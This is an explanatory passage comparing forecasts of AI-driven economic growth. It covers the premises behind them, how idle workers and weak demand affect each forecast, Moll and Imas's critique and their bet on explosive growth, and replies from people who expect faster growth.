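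Aghion and Bunel have evidence against that outcome. In their data, French firms and industries that automated tended to employ more people. But those firms adopted technologies that did far less of people's work than AI does in Aghion and Bunel's forecast, and a growing firm can take customers from its rivals. Their forecast depends more on re-employment than Acemoglu's because AI displaces more people in it.

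### Forecasts that rest on research

The third kind of forecast depends least on ordinary workers. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth takes off because AI improves the software and chips that do research. Idle workers would affect this process mainly by reducing the money available for research. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment of nearly 12 percent lowers output by about 3 percent. If research spending also fell by 3 percent, the ratio of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues implies that the stock of ideas would end up about 1 percent smaller.

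The research premise is separate from the premise about AI workers. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and Besiroglu consider it implausible that AI research could speed itself up into an intelligence explosion, but they still expect explosive economic growth. Davidson's earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), combined the two premises. Like Besiroglu, Davidson linked past accelerations in growth to a time when people could accumulate labor.

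Cunningham's collection includes a milder research forecast from 2023, in which Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek supposed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. Those workers account for about 60 percent of output, so output rises by 18 percent over ten years. Faster innovation then adds a percentage point to growth every year. Like the cost-saving forecasts, the 18 percent gain depends on re-employment. In semi-endogenous models, the extra percentage point of growth would last only if research effort kept growing faster than before.

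Even people close to the technology do not know how strong the loop is. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025) lists four possible results of automating AI research: a singularity, a faster trend, a one-time boost, or just enough help to keep the present trend going. Shenk suggests watching whether research output begins to rise with computing power instead of with the number of researchers.

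### How exposed each forecast is

The table compares the main forecasts by premise. "Exposure" is how much a forecast would change if AI workers or displaced people were idle for the same reasons that keep people idle today.

| Forecast | Premise behind the number | Number | Full employment? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Investment buys AI workers and machines | 30% a year or more | Assumed | Medium: AI workers need equipment and customers |
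| *GATE* | The same, with AI learning tasks gradually | Over 20% a year at 30% of tasks | Assumed by default | Medium: idleness slows growth but does not stop it |
| Acemoglu | Small savings on few tasks | 0.07 points a year | Assumed | High in proportion, small in size |
| Aghion and Bunel | Larger savings on more tasks | 0.68 points a year | Assumed | High |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Savings plus much new capital | 15% in 2030 | Not assumed | Low for job search, high for weak demand |
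| Jones and Tonetti | Machines take over tasks, weak links remain | 2.5% a year by 2075, or nearly 10% by 2040 | Assumed | Medium: slow retraining delays growth |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI speeds up research | Singularity within six years | Matters little | Low |

Weak demand could affect all seven forecasts. The economist Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that almost all studies of AI look at supply, and that few ask what the higher productivity will be for. Her description fits six of the seven forecasts. The seventh, by Korinek and colleagues, models unemployment but also leaves out a shortage of customers.

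### Five assumptions and a bet

Ben Moll and Alex Imas criticize the high forecasts more broadly. They accept that AI's abilities are improving extremely fast, but deny that economic growth will keep pace. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. In their view, double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years needs all of the following:

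1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

The objection from idle workers applies to the first three. Firms leave people idle today when they cannot reorganize their work, lack equipment or have too few customers, and they would leave AI workers idle for the same reasons. The objection does not apply to cyberattacks and has little bearing on research.

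Moll and Imas warn against thinking of AI as a million new workers added to the economy. Their second and third assumptions point to two differences. A million people would bring the full range of human skills, so they could spread across every kind of job, while AI workers would crowd into the tasks they can do. People would also spend their wages, which creates demand for part of what they make. AI workers would spend nothing, so their owners or somebody else would have to buy the extra output. The comparison therefore makes AI look more useful than it is while important human tasks remain, although it also leaves out that AI workers, unlike people, could double in number every year.

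Double-digit growth does not require all five assumptions. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from research, and *GATE* includes no technological progress outside AI. A short burst of double-digit growth requires the first three assumptions and no disaster of the kind covered by the fourth. Only lasting acceleration requires the fifth.

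Moll and Imas's strongest argument is arithmetic. They ask readers to guess how much richer the country will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a lot but takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. At 16.6 percent a year, people would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. At 30 percent, they would be about 50 times as rich in 15 years. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling output by the fifteenth takes more than 6 percent a year for the other ten. Moll and Imas therefore regard 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline, though they call the uncertainty enormous and say they are not making a forecast.

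Moll has also bet money on this, on terms given in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level up to a year earlier. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, a rebound from a recession does not count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems.

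Employing nearly all idle workers would add at most 8 percent to output, about half of what the fast-growth side needs to win this bet. But that side could win even while unemployment was high. If the population grew by half a percent in the last year of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output per person would rise by 14.8 percent despite 12 percent unemployment. That is within the range of 14.5 to 15.5 percent where the bet's terms call for waiting for the government's third estimate.

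EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a larger version of the wager in November. Moll would pay $80,000 or win $20,000, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel is on the fast-growth side.

### Replies from people who expect faster growth

At odds of four to one, betting on fast growth pays on average if the chance of it is above 20 percent. MacAskill could take that side of the bet and still agree with Moll that growth of 4 or 5 percent is the most probable outcome.

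Potlogea and Ho, writing before Moll and Imas, argue that confident scepticism is hard to justify. They added the objections sceptics raise to a standard growth model and still found large accelerations in most simulations. Their example of an extreme position is a less than 1 percent chance that growth will exceed 30 percent a year this century. Moll and Imas do not hold that view. They say standard theory allows a growth explosion and make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

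Coey's complaint that economists' models leave out digital workers is weaker against Moll and Imas than against Jones and Tonetti, because Moll and Imas accept the theory.

Several of the apparent opponents agree about the near future. In the Dwarkesh interview, Erdil and Besiroglu expect the economy to double every year once AI can replace people, but not before about 2045. Moll and Imas's claim covers the years to about 2041, so both pairs could be right. Both disagree with forecasters like Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who expect the acceleration much sooner.

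Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two camps stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the cause. They are less clearly divided over jobs. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) describes a survey of tech workers, economists and professional forecasters in which the fastest AI scenarios combined growth not seen since the Second World War with a smaller share of people in the labor force. These experts evidently think an economy can boom without employing everyone.
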